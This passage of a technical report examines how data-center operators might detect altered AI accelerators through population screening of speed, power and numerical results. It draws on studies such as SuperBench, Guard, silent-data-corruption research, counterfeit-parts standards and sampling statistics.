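Power management was the main cause of the differences in matrix multiplication speed. A V100 may draw up to 300 watts, and if it exceeds that limit, a controller on the chip lowers the clock frequency. Because of process variation, some chips need more power than others to run at the same frequency, so they reach the limit sooner. On Vortex, one GPU settled at 1,327 megahertz and another at 1,440, although both were at 44 degrees Celsius and drew nearly the same power. The slower one took 8 percent longer. Programs that mostly wait for memory seldom reach the limit, so the clock stays at its maximum and speed hardly varies.

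The power limit also makes extra power harder to detect. Suppose an alteration constantly draws 6 watts on a GPU running at its 300-watt limit. The controller slows the chip until the total is back to 300 watts, so the power reading does not change. The clock falls by at most about 2 percent, because the rest of the chip has 2 percent less power. If run time has a standard deviation of 1.5 percent, a 2 percent slowdown has a detectability of about 1.3, and a three-sigma limit would flag fewer than one altered chip in twenty.

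Measuring below the limit avoids this problem, but power then varies more. The median power during LAMMPS was about 180 watts, and a variation of 20 percent suggests a standard deviation of 6.7 watts. The extra 6 watts would have a detectability of only 0.9, compared with 3 in the earlier invented example, where idle chips had a standard deviation of 2 watts.

Comparing only GPUs that run at the same clock frequency can remove most of the variation in speed. On Summit, the correlation between frequency and run time was −0.99, so only about 14 percent of the spread in run time would remain. A slowdown with some other cause, such as faulty memory, would be about seven times easier to detect. But this comparison would completely hide the 6-watt alteration, because that alteration slows the chip only by lowering its clock frequency.

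Some of the outliers had nothing to do with the GPU chips. Two GPUs in one Frontera cabinet ran more than a second slower than the median, were 16 degrees cooler, and drew 59 watts less. Sinha and colleagues showed the data to the cluster's administrators, who flagged the pump that circulates the cabinet's cooling oil for investigation. In one Summit cabinet, seven of the 16 nodes (servers holding several GPUs) had GPUs that drew unusually little power, down to 255 watts. The study does not explain why.

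The differences also persisted. On Summit and Longhorn, a typical GPU's speed varied by less than half a percent from run to run. Eight of Longhorn's ten slowest GPUs at matrix multiplication were also outliers when training ResNet-50. Corona's GPUs were less consistent, typically varying by 6 percent between runs.

### Newer chips and larger fleets

In *PRISM*, Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20,000 GPUs in Meta's data centers, from the V100 to the H200. The time for the same matrix multiplication varied between GPUs by 1.64 to 14.04 percent, depending on the hardware and the test. When they ran a test 1,000 times on one typical GPU, the run time varied by 0.98 to 6.46 percent.

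Heat appears to be a major cause. During the repeated tests, software temperature limits caused 76 percent of the changes in clock frequency. Golden and colleagues also recorded the average clock frequencies of 286,212 H100s at full load, which ranged from about 945 to 1,980 megahertz. In a fleet this large, a chip may run at half the speed of another simply because its rack is hot, though the same gap would be alarming on a test bench.

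A smaller and better-controlled study found less variation. *ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs identical programs on every node of a cluster in Erlangen, Germany, every two weeks. Each run lasts at least ten minutes, and the system records speed, power, frequency and temperature. Matrix multiplication on 304 A100s varied by less than 5 percent over about eight months. Results from a single component stayed within 1 percent.

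The 5 percent spread is probably not much tighter than the 8 percent that Sinha and colleagues found. Ujeniya and colleagues report the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which in a normal distribution is 3.3 standard deviations, while the 8 percent spread covers 5.4. Both therefore correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.5 percent. The two studies used different generations of GPU, so their agreement is evidence that 1.5 percent is a reasonable starting point for well-maintained clusters.

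Performance varied much less when the GPUs ran a program limited by memory speed, by less than 0.05 percent on A40s, H100s and H200s. A small change in memory speed could therefore stand out, but a change in the arithmetic circuits might not affect this test.

Ujeniya and colleagues concluded that each component has its own pattern of speed, power and frequency. Other studies partly support this. *GEM* (2026) found that the same GPUs in a group were fastest and slowest whether they processed few or many requests at once. *Methodology for GPU Frequency Switching Latency Measurement* (2025) found that four A100s in the same server took different amounts of time to change their clock frequency. An operator could add measurements like these to a chip's fingerprint.

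But the pattern may be hard to see during normal use. *PACER* (2026) reports that a single AMD MI300X varies considerably over time when it runs large language models, because the models make short, changing demands on the chip. Earlier work had found little such variation. An operator who wants a fingerprint should therefore interrupt customers' work for a while to run a fixed, steady program on the accelerator.

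### SuperBench and whole distributions

Microsoft routinely tests nodes in its Azure cloud by comparing them with their peers. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) explain in *SuperBench* that AI hardware contains spare parts, such as extra network links and memory rows, which can fail one after another without an obvious fault. The node keeps working but gradually becomes slower or less reliable. SuperBench tests nodes before customers use them, and again when the risk of a fault seems high.

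Each benchmark, or standard test program, produces either a single reading or a series of readings from repeated steps. SuperBench compares the whole series with a reference, because a node with a normal average may still slow down at times. Let F(x) be the share of a node's readings that are at or below x. For two nodes,

distance = ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| / max(F₁(x), F₂(x)) dx

similarity = 1 − distance

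The distance is meant to lie between 0 and 1, but the printed formula gives it in the units of the readings, so the example below divides every reading by 100, the highest value. Each node has four readings of training speed, in images per second.

| Node | Readings | Average | Distance from reference | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 98, 98, 98, 98 | 98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
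| B | 100, 100, 100, 92 | 98 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Nodes A and B have the same average, but with a threshold of 0.95 only B fails. For any x between 92 and 100, a quarter of B's readings are at or below x and none of the reference's are, so the fraction inside the integral is 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. That interval is 0.08 wide after scaling, so the distance is 0.08. The division makes the method very sensitive to occasional slow readings. One reading of 92 among a thousand readings of 100 would give the same distance if the reference never fell below 100.

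SuperBench derives the reference from the nodes' own results. It chooses the node whose results are most similar to those of all the others and excludes every node whose similarity to it is 0.95 or less. It then repeats both steps with the remaining nodes until no more are excluded. Later tests compare each node with this reference but count only worse performance, so a node that is faster than the reference passes, however large the difference.

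Xiong and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.95 empirically, to suit their requirements. They had no independent list of faulty nodes to check it against, so they defined any node with a failure or a drop in performance as defective. They judged the method by how clearly it separated defective nodes from healthy ones, dividing the distance of the nearest defective node by that of the farthest healthy one. On 144 nodes with AMD MI250X GPUs, this ratio was 65.7 for GPT-2, a language model, against about 8 for two standard outlier methods. For four other models it was between 3.6 and 6.1, close to the better of the standard methods. A wide gap makes the classifications more consistent, but it does not prove that the flagged nodes were physically faulty.

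In a dataset of more than 3,000 nodes with over 24,000 A100s, SuperBench found 10.36 percent of the nodes defective. Most of these defects were probably outside the GPU chips. A network adapter test flagged 6.04 percent of nodes, while the GPU matrix-multiplication test flagged only 0.23 percent. Microsoft collected the data over 90 days while building the clusters, so the nodes were new.

Whether a performance problem was detected depended heavily on the choice of test. Some A100 nodes slowed down only when they computed and communicated at the same time, because the two activities interfered in the GPU's cache, a small fast memory. Testing each activity separately revealed no problem. In another set of nodes with performance problems, 21.5 percent were slow on only one of six common workloads.

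Running every test takes a long time, so SuperBench also predicts which nodes are likely to fail and selects tests that found many past defects for the time they took. In a 30-day simulation, this reduced testing from about 100 hours per node to 8, and the time between failures was slightly longer than when every test was run. This is a sensible way to find familiar faults, but the selection method assigns no value to a test that has never found a defect, even if it is the only one that would reveal an alteration.

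### Live monitoring with Guard

Guard, a system built at Amazon (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026), also uses measurements from running jobs. It is designed to find nodes that pass ordinary health checks but are slow in real work. In large-scale training, a single slow node can delay the whole job because thousands of GPUs repeatedly stop and wait for one another.

Every 30 to 60 seconds, Guard collects readings such as temperature, clock frequency, power draw and network errors. It compares each node with others in the same job instead of using fixed limits, and flags a node only if several readings remain unusual for some time. What happens next depends on how much the training job has slowed:

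- If there is no slowdown, the node stays in the job under closer observation.
- If the slowdown is about 10 percent, the operators wait until the job next saves its progress before acting.
- If it is 20 percent or more, they restart the job at once with a replacement node.

Suspect nodes then go through one to two hours of offline tests. Guard measures each GPU's sustained arithmetic speed and the connections between GPUs, then pairs the node with another to test the network. Liu and colleagues found that two nodes were usually enough to reveal a bad network path. Nodes that pass return to service, and the rest stay out for repair.

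The system wrongly flagged 12.4 percent of 1,000 healthy samples and detected 92.2 percent of 1,000 degraded ones. The paper doesn't explain how the team decided which samples were truly degraded. The effect on training is more persuasive. The average time between failures rose from 6.6 hours with standard tests alone to 16.7 hours with the full system, and the GPUs did more than three times as much useful arithmetic.

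The causes were ordinary, such as heat, failing network adapters, poor power delivery and badly configured processors. In one server, a GPU at 50 degrees ran at 1.93 gigahertz and another at 77 degrees ran at 1.38 gigahertz. Guard's readings could help a security investigation, but it responds to lost speed, so it would leave an altered accelerator in service if the training job ran normally.

### Chips that return wrong results

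Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns a wrong result without signalling an error. Error-correcting codes protect most of an accelerator's memory, but *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* notes that some hardware blocks have no such protection. The paper adds that healthy nodes can start to produce errors as they age.

Meta is the usual source for how common this is. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites Meta's finding that about one machine in 1,000 was affected, and says that large training runs can expect an incident every one to two weeks. ZenML's *LLMOps database* gives Meta's rate as about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the temporary errors that cosmic rays cause. A machine contains several devices, so the two figures for Meta's rate are not quite the same.

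A newer study, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describes AEGIS, a system that found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every five days on 16,000 GPUs, and one faulty GPU per roughly 300 GPU-years. Both rates are minimums because they include only the errors that AEGIS caught.

Chips that silently corrupt data are hard to find with standard tests. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 23 defective GPUs from training at ByteDance, and synthetic tests missed more than 60 percent of them. The errors often appeared only with particular data, and many of the defects developed as the GPUs aged. The errors did not come from the GPUs' memory, which had error correction. One defective GPU could spoil several training jobs before anyone identified it.

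An operator can look for signs of trouble in the training itself. An online note, *silent data corruption*, suggests watching for invalid numbers and sudden jumps in the loss (a measure of the model's error), and repeating some calculations to check the answers. AEGIS uses a check that takes little computation to notice possible corruption and a more conclusive one to confirm it, and slows training by 0.86 percent. But many errors leave no obvious sign. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) deliberately introduced faults while training models with up to 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), and found that some corruption may behave like harmless numerical noise. Its detection method looks for harmful updates to the model and then repeats the latest training step.

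Defective GPUs are scarce, so much of the research uses simulated faults. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent GPU faults in 7,664 training runs. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used more than three million simulator hours to introduce faults into the logic gates of a GPU design. Faults that flipped any bits in the result usually flipped more than one, so experiments that flip a single bit at a time may imitate real defects poorly. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) instead compared training on real faulty nodes with training on healthy ones.

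Comparing numerical results has a major advantage over comparing speed or power because process variation does not change the correct answer. Two sound GPUs of the same model should return identical numbers if they perform the same operations in the same order, so even one wrong bit is significant. The order matters because computers round their results. In single-precision arithmetic, starting with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting 100 million and then adding 1 gives 1. GPU programs often vary the order to save time, and an operator would have to prevent this during the test.

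The comparison could reveal a hardware Trojan that alters results, but only if the test activates it. If a defective chip gets one calculation in a million wrong, three million random calculations have a 95 percent chance of exposing it. As in functional testing, a Trojan triggered by one rare value would probably stay dormant, and one that only leaks data would not change the results. Two chips with the same Trojan would also produce matching results.

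### How often unaltered chips look suspicious

Outright failures are far more common than silent ones. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta's experience of a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs, or about one for every five years of GPU operation.

The table applies the published rates to a fleet of 10,000 accelerators in 1,250 nodes of eight. The last column is a rough estimate because rates differ between fleets.

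| Event | Reported rate | Expected number in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Node fails at least one SuperBench test | 10.36% of nodes | 130 nodes |
| Node fails SuperBench's GPU matrix test | 0.23% of nodes | 3 nodes |
| Node slows down on a real workload, Azure | 4.7% of nodes in three months | 59 nodes in three months |
| Hardware failure interrupts training, Meta | One per 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs | About 2,000 a year |
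| Device silently corrupts data, Meta | About 1 in 1,000 | 10 accelerators |
| AEGIS identifies a faulty GPU | 13 in 35 million GPU-hours | 33 a year |

None of these studies attributes an anomaly to tampering, but none looked for it. An inspector who treated every anomaly as a possible attack would have more than 2,000 cases a year, nearly all of them false alarms if altered chips are rare. Restricting the search to the GPU itself would leave far fewer cases. SuperBench's matrix test would flag only three nodes in this fleet, and an inspector could reasonably examine all 24 of their accelerators.

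### From fault-finding to security

These systems are good evidence that an operator can compare thousands of accelerators at an acceptable cost, but much weaker evidence that the comparison would find an altered one. No team put a deliberately altered accelerator in its fleet, so the detection rate has not been measured.

The purpose of the systems also limits what they can find. Operators want to know whether a node is slow or returns wrong results, and an alteration that leaves ordinary workloads unchanged causes neither problem. The accelerator Trojans described earlier from *HAMLOCK* mostly raised power by less than 0.05 percent. For a GPU drawing 180 watts, that is less than 0.09 watts, compared with a standard deviation of 6.7 watts on Longhorn. A stricter threshold would flag many unaltered chips but few additional altered ones.

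An operator could still adapt the methods for security. SuperBench could flag nodes that are unusually fast as well as slow, and Guard could send a node with odd power readings for testing even when training was running normally. These changes might reveal a substituted part or extra circuitry that is always active. They would also produce more false alarms, especially if the operator compared nodes that differ in cooling, age or software.

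Comparing each accelerator with its own history is probably a more promising way to detect changes made during repair or maintenance. If the 1 percent spread that Ujeniya and colleagues report for a single component covers the same percentiles as the 5 percent spread between components, its standard deviation is about 0.3 percent. If an accelerator came back from repair 1 percent slower, a three-sigma limit based on the rest of the fleet would catch the change about 1 percent of the time, whereas one based on the accelerator's own earlier readings would catch it about 61 percent of the time. The rest of the fleet is still useful for checking whether a software update caused the slowdown, because an update should slow the other accelerators too.

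## When the population mixes different kinds of chip

Population screening works best on a homogeneous population, in which the chips' parameters all come from one distribution because the chips share a design, manufacturing process, history and test conditions. *MIL-DTL-2439F*, a US military specification that does not concern chips, similarly requires every inspection lot to come from one manufacturer and one unchanged process, with the same materials, methods and drawing revisions. Accelerators in a data center seldom meet that standard, even when they all have the same model name.

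### What makes accelerators of one model differ

The table lists the main causes and what a buyer can usually find out about each.

| Cause | Likely effect on readings | What a buyer can usually know |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication site | Shifts in speed, leakage and wiring resistance | Country of origin, if the documents are honest |
| Design revision | Different delays or power after a mask correction | Sometimes a revision code |
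| Speed grade | A selected range of speed or leakage | The grade, but not the factory's sorting data |
| Disabled cores | Different power and heat across the die | How many cores work, seldom which ones |
| Memory supplier | Different memory timing and power | Seldom anything without the maker's help |
| Test equipment | Offsets between testers or test sites | Only the equipment used in the buyer's own tests |
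| Firmware | Different power limits and clock settings | The version that the device reports |
| Cooling | Different temperature, leakage and clock speed | Everything, in the buyer's own data center |
| Age | Slower transistors | Time since purchase, but not earlier use |
| Resale | Unknown wear, repairs and replaced parts | What the seller discloses |

Software can identify a working unit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly denies RTX 5090 warranty over faded serial number* notes that Nvidia's management program displays a graphics card's serial number. Nvidia's monitoring tool for servers gives the exact model and a unique identifier for each GPU, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). But a buyer can learn little from a serial number about the production lot, the factory tester or the source of the memory unless the manufacturer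 shares its records.

These hidden differences can be large enough to measure. In *Electronic Forensic Techniques for Manufacturer Attribution*, Helinski, Cole and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories compared copies of one test chip from two factories. They had 79 working chips from a single lot at the first factory and 80 from two lots at the second. Each chip carried 512 small resistors, capacitors and ring oscillators. A classifier that combined the measurements distinguished the two factories with up to 98.7 percent accuracy, and the second factory's two lots with up to 98.8 percent.

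Using only one kind of measurement was much less reliable. With a single threshold, about 4 percent of chips were attributed to the wrong factory using the best type of capacitor, and 30 to 44 percent using the various ring oscillators, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The chips came from a 350-nanometre process, which is decades older than those used for current accelerators, and their circuits were designed to reveal process differences. The first factory supplied only one lot, so part of the difference between factories may be a difference between lots. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that two uncompromised lots of one design can form clearly separate groups.

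### Masking and swamping

Every limit passes some bad chips or rejects some sound ones, and mixing lots can make both errors much worse.

Suppose half of a buyer's accelerators come from a lot centred at 100 and half from a lot centred at 110, each with a standard deviation of 2. The overall mean is 105. Each lot's centre is 5 away from it, so the pooled standard deviation is

σ = √(2² + 5²) = 5.4

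Six-sigma limits are then about 73 and 137. A chip from the first lot that reads 114 passes easily, even though it is seven standard deviations from the centre of its own lot. The ordinary difference between the lots hides the outlier, an effect called masking.

Robust statistics do not help here. The median is also 105, and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 5 because a typical chip lies 5 from the median. That corresponds to a spread of 7.4, which makes the limits even wider.

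The opposite error is swamping, in which honest chips are flagged as outliers. Atkinson and Riani, in *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, use the term for false alarms on good data. Suppose 95 percent of the chips come from the lot centred at 100 and 5 percent from another honest lot centred at 115, again with a standard deviation of 2. The larger lot largely determines the median and MAD, so the upper limit is about 113 and about 86 percent of the second lot exceeds it. In a delivery of 1,500 chips, about 64 of the 75 chips from the second lot would be falsely flagged.

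| Method, with limits six spreads from the centre | Equal shares at 100 and 110 | 95% at 100 and 5% at 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation of all chips | 73 to 137 | 78 to 124 |
| Median and MAD of all chips | 61 to 149 | 87 to 113 |
| First lot alone | 88 to 112 | 88 to 112 |

Using the ordinary mean and standard deviation would avoid nearly all the false alarms in the second case, but it would also pass a chip from the majority lot that read 120, ten standard deviations from that lot's centre.

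In both examples, an engineer who plotted the readings would probably notice two peaks. But an equal mix of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation has only one peak when their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. If the lots were centred at 100 and 104, each with a standard deviation of 2, the plot would have a single peak and the pooled standard deviation would be 2.8. To fail the upper six-sigma limit, a chip from the first lot would have to read about 119, which is 9.5 of its lot's standard deviations above its lot's centre.

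### Why one bell curve is often a poor fit

Advanced manufacturing adds differences between chips even within a lot. Aftkhar Aslam of yieldWerx told Semiconductor Engineering that wafer thickness and differences between zones of a wafer affect which screening rules apply, and that neighbouring dies complicate testing further. yieldWerx's *Advancing Outlier & Quality Control Methodologies* says that the distribution of test readings may be lopsided or have several peaks. The company's software therefore accounts for the wafer zone, the test site and the die's position within the area that the mask prints in one exposure.

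The last two probably matter less for the largest accelerators, because only one such die fits in each exposure and testers measure few of them at once. Testers measure one to four large advanced digital chips at a time, compared with 16 to 4,000 microcontrollers, according to figures from the equipment maker Teradyne in Semiconductor Engineering's *Coping with Parallel Test Site-to-Site Variation*. Separating test sites gave Freescale its biggest improvement, but accelerators may have fewer sites to separate.

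Distributions with several peaks also occur in older manufacturing processes. Helinski and colleagues found them in many of their measurements on 350-nanometre chips, sometimes among copies of the same circuit on one chip.

Combining several dies in one package creates additional groups. Suppose an accelerator contains two dies, and each is equally likely to come from a wafer whose dies average 50 watts at idle or from one whose dies average 55. If the assembly plant pairs them at random, a quarter of the accelerators will average 100 watts, half will average 105 and a quarter will average 110. If half the packages also carry memory from a supplier whose stacks draw 4 watts more, there are six groups, centred at 100, 104, 105, 109, 110 and 114 watts. With a standard deviation of 1 watt for each die, the groups at 104 and 105 watts would merge into a single peak, as would those at 109 and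 110.

Evidence from ordinary DRAM, the type of memory in those stacks, suggests that suppliers' products differ measurably. *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019) proposes identifying a module's manufacturer, capacity and grade from its latency, the time it takes to move charge from one place to another. If an inspector did not know there were two suppliers and pooled their products, these differences would widen the spread.

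Sorting chips into speed grades changes the shape of the distribution again, because it removes chips on one or both sides of a cut-off. An engineer can use other methods when the readings are not normally distributed. Semiconductor Engineering reports that the car industry's guideline allows this if there is good statistical justification.

### Screening each group separately

Stratification means dividing the chips into groups that should be homogeneous and calculating limits for each group. If the lot labels are correct, it solves the problem in both earlier examples. The first lot's limits are 88 and 112, so the chip that reads 114 fails. The lot centred at 115 has limits of 103 and 127, so nearly all of its uncompromised chips pass.

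The groups soon become too small, though. If a buyer divides 1,500 accelerators by two memory suppliers, two kinds of cooling, three firmware versions and four delivery dates, the 48 groups average 31 chips each. An ordinary six-sigma screen can't flag anything in a group with fewer than 38 readings.

One solution is to estimate a separate centre for each group but a single spread from all the groups. The spread would then have a standard error of about 2 percent, compared with about 13 percent when estimated from a single group of 31 chips. This works only if the groups have similar spreads. If old chips vary more than new ones, a shared spread would produce too many false alarms among the old chips and miss some outliers among the new.

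Splitting the data also helps little when most of the variation is within each group. According to a Semiconductor Engineering article on leakage screening, the spread within one wafer can be close to the spread of the whole process in advanced processes. If the standard deviation within a wafer is 90 percent of the overall standard deviation, wafer-by-wafer limits are only 10 percent narrower, and each is estimated from far fewer dies.

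The choice of groups also affects security. If a repair shop altered the units it handled, screening repaired accelerators separately would compare them mainly with one another, and the alteration would largely cancel out, as it does when every chip in a lot is altered.

### Labels that may be false

Stratification depends on accurate labels, but people who sell or ship chips sometimes have a reason to change them. Helinski and colleagues note that a seller may mark counterfeit parts to match the customer's order even though the parts come from another lot, manufacturer or quality grade, or from old equipment. Chowdhury, Ganji and Forte (2020) put relabelled and reused chips at about 80 to 90 percent of all counterfeits.

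In March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing three people connected with the server maker Supermicro of diverting Nvidia-powered servers to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026), the alleged scheme used false paperwork and thousands of empty dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Camera images showed workers using hair dryers to move serial-number stickers from real servers to dummies. The Vanguard USA reports that a broker later pleaded guilty in a $2.5 billion case over diverted Nvidia servers. The indictment concerned where the servers went, and the reports do not mention altered chips. However, an inspector who grouped servers by those stickers would have put them in the wrong groups.

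Markings on a chip can also be false. Thubron, in *Repair shop discovers near-perfect fake RTX 4090 with laser-etched VRAM*, describes a consumer graphics card whose processor and memory chips appeared to have new, counterfeit engravings. The processor resembled one from the previous generation. An experienced technician missed the fraud until he examined the board under a microscope. The computer could not detect the card, so a simple speed test could not have exposed the older processor.

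A false label can hide an outlier from a screen that uses separate limits for each lot. If the chip reading 114 carried the second lot's label, it would be only two standard deviations from the centre of its supposed lot. False labels can also contaminate the reference group and widen its limits for every other chip.

An inspector can check some labels against measurements. *A Machine Learning Approach to Fab-of-origin Attestation* (Ahmadi, Bidmeshki and colleagues, 2016) uses test readings to distinguish chips made at an approved factory from chips of unknown or unwanted origin. A chip whose readings do not fit its stated factory deserves attention even if it is not an outlier in the combined population.

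But these checks also make mistakes. The classifier that Helinski and colleagues used to separate two lots was 98.8 percent accurate at best. At that rate, it would misplace about 18 of 1,500 correctly labelled chips. Chowdhury and colleagues reached at best 90 percent accuracy in distinguishing ordinary from automotive-grade voltage regulators made by four vendors. If errors were equally common in both grades, their classifier would misplace about 150 of 1,500 correctly labelled parts. The inspector also needs trustworthy examples from each lot or grade to train such a classifier.

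### Regression on known causes

Temperature and age vary continuously, so dividing chips into groups by either would waste information. Regression instead estimates how much each known cause changes a reading and subtracts the expected effect. For idle power and temperature, the fitted equation might be

expected power = 100 + 0.5 × (temperature − 40)

with power in watts and temperature in degrees Celsius. An accelerator at 60 degrees that draws 112 watts has an expected power of 110 and a residual of only 2. Another that draws 112 watts at 40 degrees has a residual of 12. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 2, the second chip is six standard deviations from the expected value, although both gave the same reading. The equation can include further terms for age, firmware and memory supplier, and it uses all the chips to estimate each effect.

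The correction is only as accurate as the equation. Ujeniya and colleagues found that temperature and performance were related differently in air-cooled and liquid-cooled nodes. An equation with one temperature effect for both would be wrong for at least one of them. If power rose by 0.5 watts per degree in air-cooled nodes but only 0.2 in liquid-cooled ones, using 0.5 for both would produce an error of 6 watts over a range of 20 degrees, which is three standard deviations in the example above.

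They also found that the relationship looked different when they combined nodes and dates than when they examined either alone. One possible reason is that a leaky chip heats itself, so it may run hotter and slower than its neighbours. Warming a normal chip by the same amount would slow it less. An engineer who estimates the effect of temperature by comparing different chips could therefore get the wrong correction for any one chip.

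Self-heating also creates a security problem. Extra circuitry that draws power warms the chip, so correcting for chip temperature removes some of the evidence. If each extra watt warms the chip by 0.1 degrees, an alteration that adds 6 watts warms it by 0.6 degrees, and correcting with the equation above removes 0.3 of those watts. That loss is small, but correcting for clock frequency could remove the alteration's whole effect on speed, as in the earlier example of a GPU at its power limit. Correcting for conditions outside the chip, such as the temperature of the incoming air or coolant, is safer.

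Regression cannot separate causes that always occur together. If every altered accelerator arrived in one delivery, and that whole delivery ran a firmware version that no other accelerators used, the firmware term would include the alteration's average effect. Installing the same firmware on some older accelerators would separate the two effects. The operator also needs records of what changed. ClusterBench, the Erlangen test system, records each node's software state before a benchmark begins.

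### Mixture models

If the labels are missing or unreliable, an engineer can try to find the groups from the readings themselves. A mixture model describes the population as a sum of several distributions. With two normal groups, it is

f(x) = p₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁) + p₂N(x; μ₂, σ₂)

where f(x) is the density of chips at reading x, p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares, and each N is a normal distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. The engineer chooses the values that make the observed readings most probable, then flags chips that are far from every group.

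For the equal lots centred at 100 and 110, this would give accepted ranges of 88 to 112 and 98 to 122, both much narrower than the single range of 73 to 137. But the chip that reads 114 would still pass, because it falls within the second lot's range. The engineer would need a correct label, or another parameter that placed the chip in the first lot, to find it.

A mixture model can also treat altered chips as a normal group. In the swamping example, the 5 percent of chips with readings centred at 115 came from an unaltered lot, but altered chips could produce exactly the same readings. The model would then fit a small group to the altered chips, and nearly all of them would pass. An inspector should look for an independent explanation of each group, such as a second memory supplier, before accepting its members as normal.

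Fitting the model can also fail. Hennig (2004), in *Breakdown Points for Maximum Likelihood Estimators of Location–Scale Mixtures*, warns that a single outlier can ruin the estimates for at least one group in a normal mixture. If the engineer fits two groups to the equal lots and one faulty reading is 1,000, the fit might use one group for that reading alone and the other for both lots. The second group would have a standard deviation of about 5.4, and the masking would return. Hennig lists two proposed remedies: distributions with heavier tails than the normal, or a separate component for stray readings. The second remedy could keep a lone altered chip out of the normal groups, but a tight cluster of altered chips could still form its own group.

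### Comparing local neighbours

A chip's neighbours can provide a reference group without labels. In a factory, these are the surrounding dies on the wafer. In a data center, they could be the other accelerators in the same server, which usually share cooling, firmware and a delivery date.

Suppose each server holds eight accelerators from the same lot. The engineer subtracts the average of the other seven from each reading. With a standard deviation of 2 within each lot, the difference has a standard deviation of

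2 × √(1 + 1/7) = 2.14

The chip that reads 114 would typically differ from its seven neighbours by 14, or 6.5 standard deviations, so it would exceed a six-sigma limit. Chips from the uncompromised lot centred at 115 would differ little from one another and would pass. The engineer can estimate the spread from the whole fleet, so having only seven neighbours matters much less than it would if each server had its own spread.

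The method loses much of its power if technicians mix lots within a server. If the chip reading 114 had three neighbours from its own lot and four from the lot centred at 110, their average would be about 105.7, only 8.3 below its reading. The differences between uncompromised chips and their neighbours would also vary more.

Altered chips are likely to be neighbours if they arrived in the same shipment and technicians installed them together. Comparing each chip with its neighbours would then cancel out their shared shift. An operator could reduce this risk by spreading each delivery across many servers, but this would mix lots, and the operator would then have to correct for the differences between them using labels or regression. The operator could also compare whole servers with one another, though this would bring back differences in cooling, age and software.

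### Mixed lots in counterfeit-parts standards

AS6171 is an aerospace standard for testing electronic parts that lack a reliable record of custody, such as some parts bought from independent brokers. Its first revision, SAE International's *Test Methods Standard; General Requirements, Suspect/Counterfeit, Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Parts* (2018), says that no amount of testing can confirm a part as authentic. Confirming that would require an unbroken chain of custody back to the manufacturer. The tests may sometimes detect malicious tampering, but they are not designed to. SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016), the companion method for judging how well a test plan works, does not cover detecting tampered devices.

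PJLA's *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for assessors of testing laboratories, summarizes how the AS6171 standard handles lots. A standard lot has more than 200 devices, and a small lot has 200 or fewer. The laboratory tests a sample and stops if it finds even one suspect part. The customer then decides whether to resume testing, with either a larger sample or the whole lot.

The checklist has no separate rule for lots of mixed origin, but it requires the laboratory to record the manufacturer, the date or lot code and the country of origin. This would allow a buyer to request a separate sample for each code. In a clause on moisture-sensitive parts, the checklist also warns that packaging labels may be false or out of date.

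PJLA says that a laboratory with neither an authentic sample nor suitable specifications for comparison may use consistency within the lot. This is a weak reference if the lot's origin is uncertain, because authentic parts from two factories may differ and counterfeits from a single source may match closely.

Mixing different kinds of chip can hide differences between parts even in the standard's simple weight check. According to ERAI's *SAE Releases "A" Revision to AS6171 Slash Sheet 2*, the laboratory weighs up to 22 parts and marks any that differ from their mean by more than 20 percent. If 20 parts weigh 10 grams and two weigh 13, the mean is 10.3 grams and the two heavier parts are 27 percent above it, so the laboratory marks both for further examination. If 11 parts weigh 10 grams and 11 weigh 13, the mean is 11.5 grams and every part is within about 13 percent of it, so the laboratory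 marks none.

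## When altered chips are rare or sent to chosen targets

If every part in an AS6171 sample passes, the buyer still has to decide how far to trust the untested parts. That depends on how many altered parts the lot could contain without one appearing in the sample, and on whether the sample came from the same population as the parts the buyer will use.

### What a clean sample rules out

If ten chips in a delivery of 10,000 accelerators are altered, an inspector who tests 300 at random has only about a 26 percent chance of finding any of them, even with a test that never misses an altered chip. The probability that the first altered chip is outside the sample is 9,700/10,000. If it is, the probability that the second is also outside is 9,699/9,999, and so on to the tenth. The product of the ten fractions is 0.737, which is the probability that the sample contains no altered chips.

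The calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without replacement. For a lot of N chips, of which K are altered, and a sample of n,

P(no altered chip in the sample) = C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

A close approximation gives the sample needed for a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip:

n = (1 − 0.05^(1/K)) × (N − (K − 1)/2)

| Altered chips among 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
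|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 100 | 95% | About 295 |

Prevalence, the share of chips that are altered, usually affects the required sample size more than the size of the lot does. If 1,000 chips in a million were altered, the inspector would need a sample of about 2,990, not much more than if ten in 10,000 were altered. A single altered chip is the exception, because finding it with 95 percent probability always requires sampling 95 percent of the lot.

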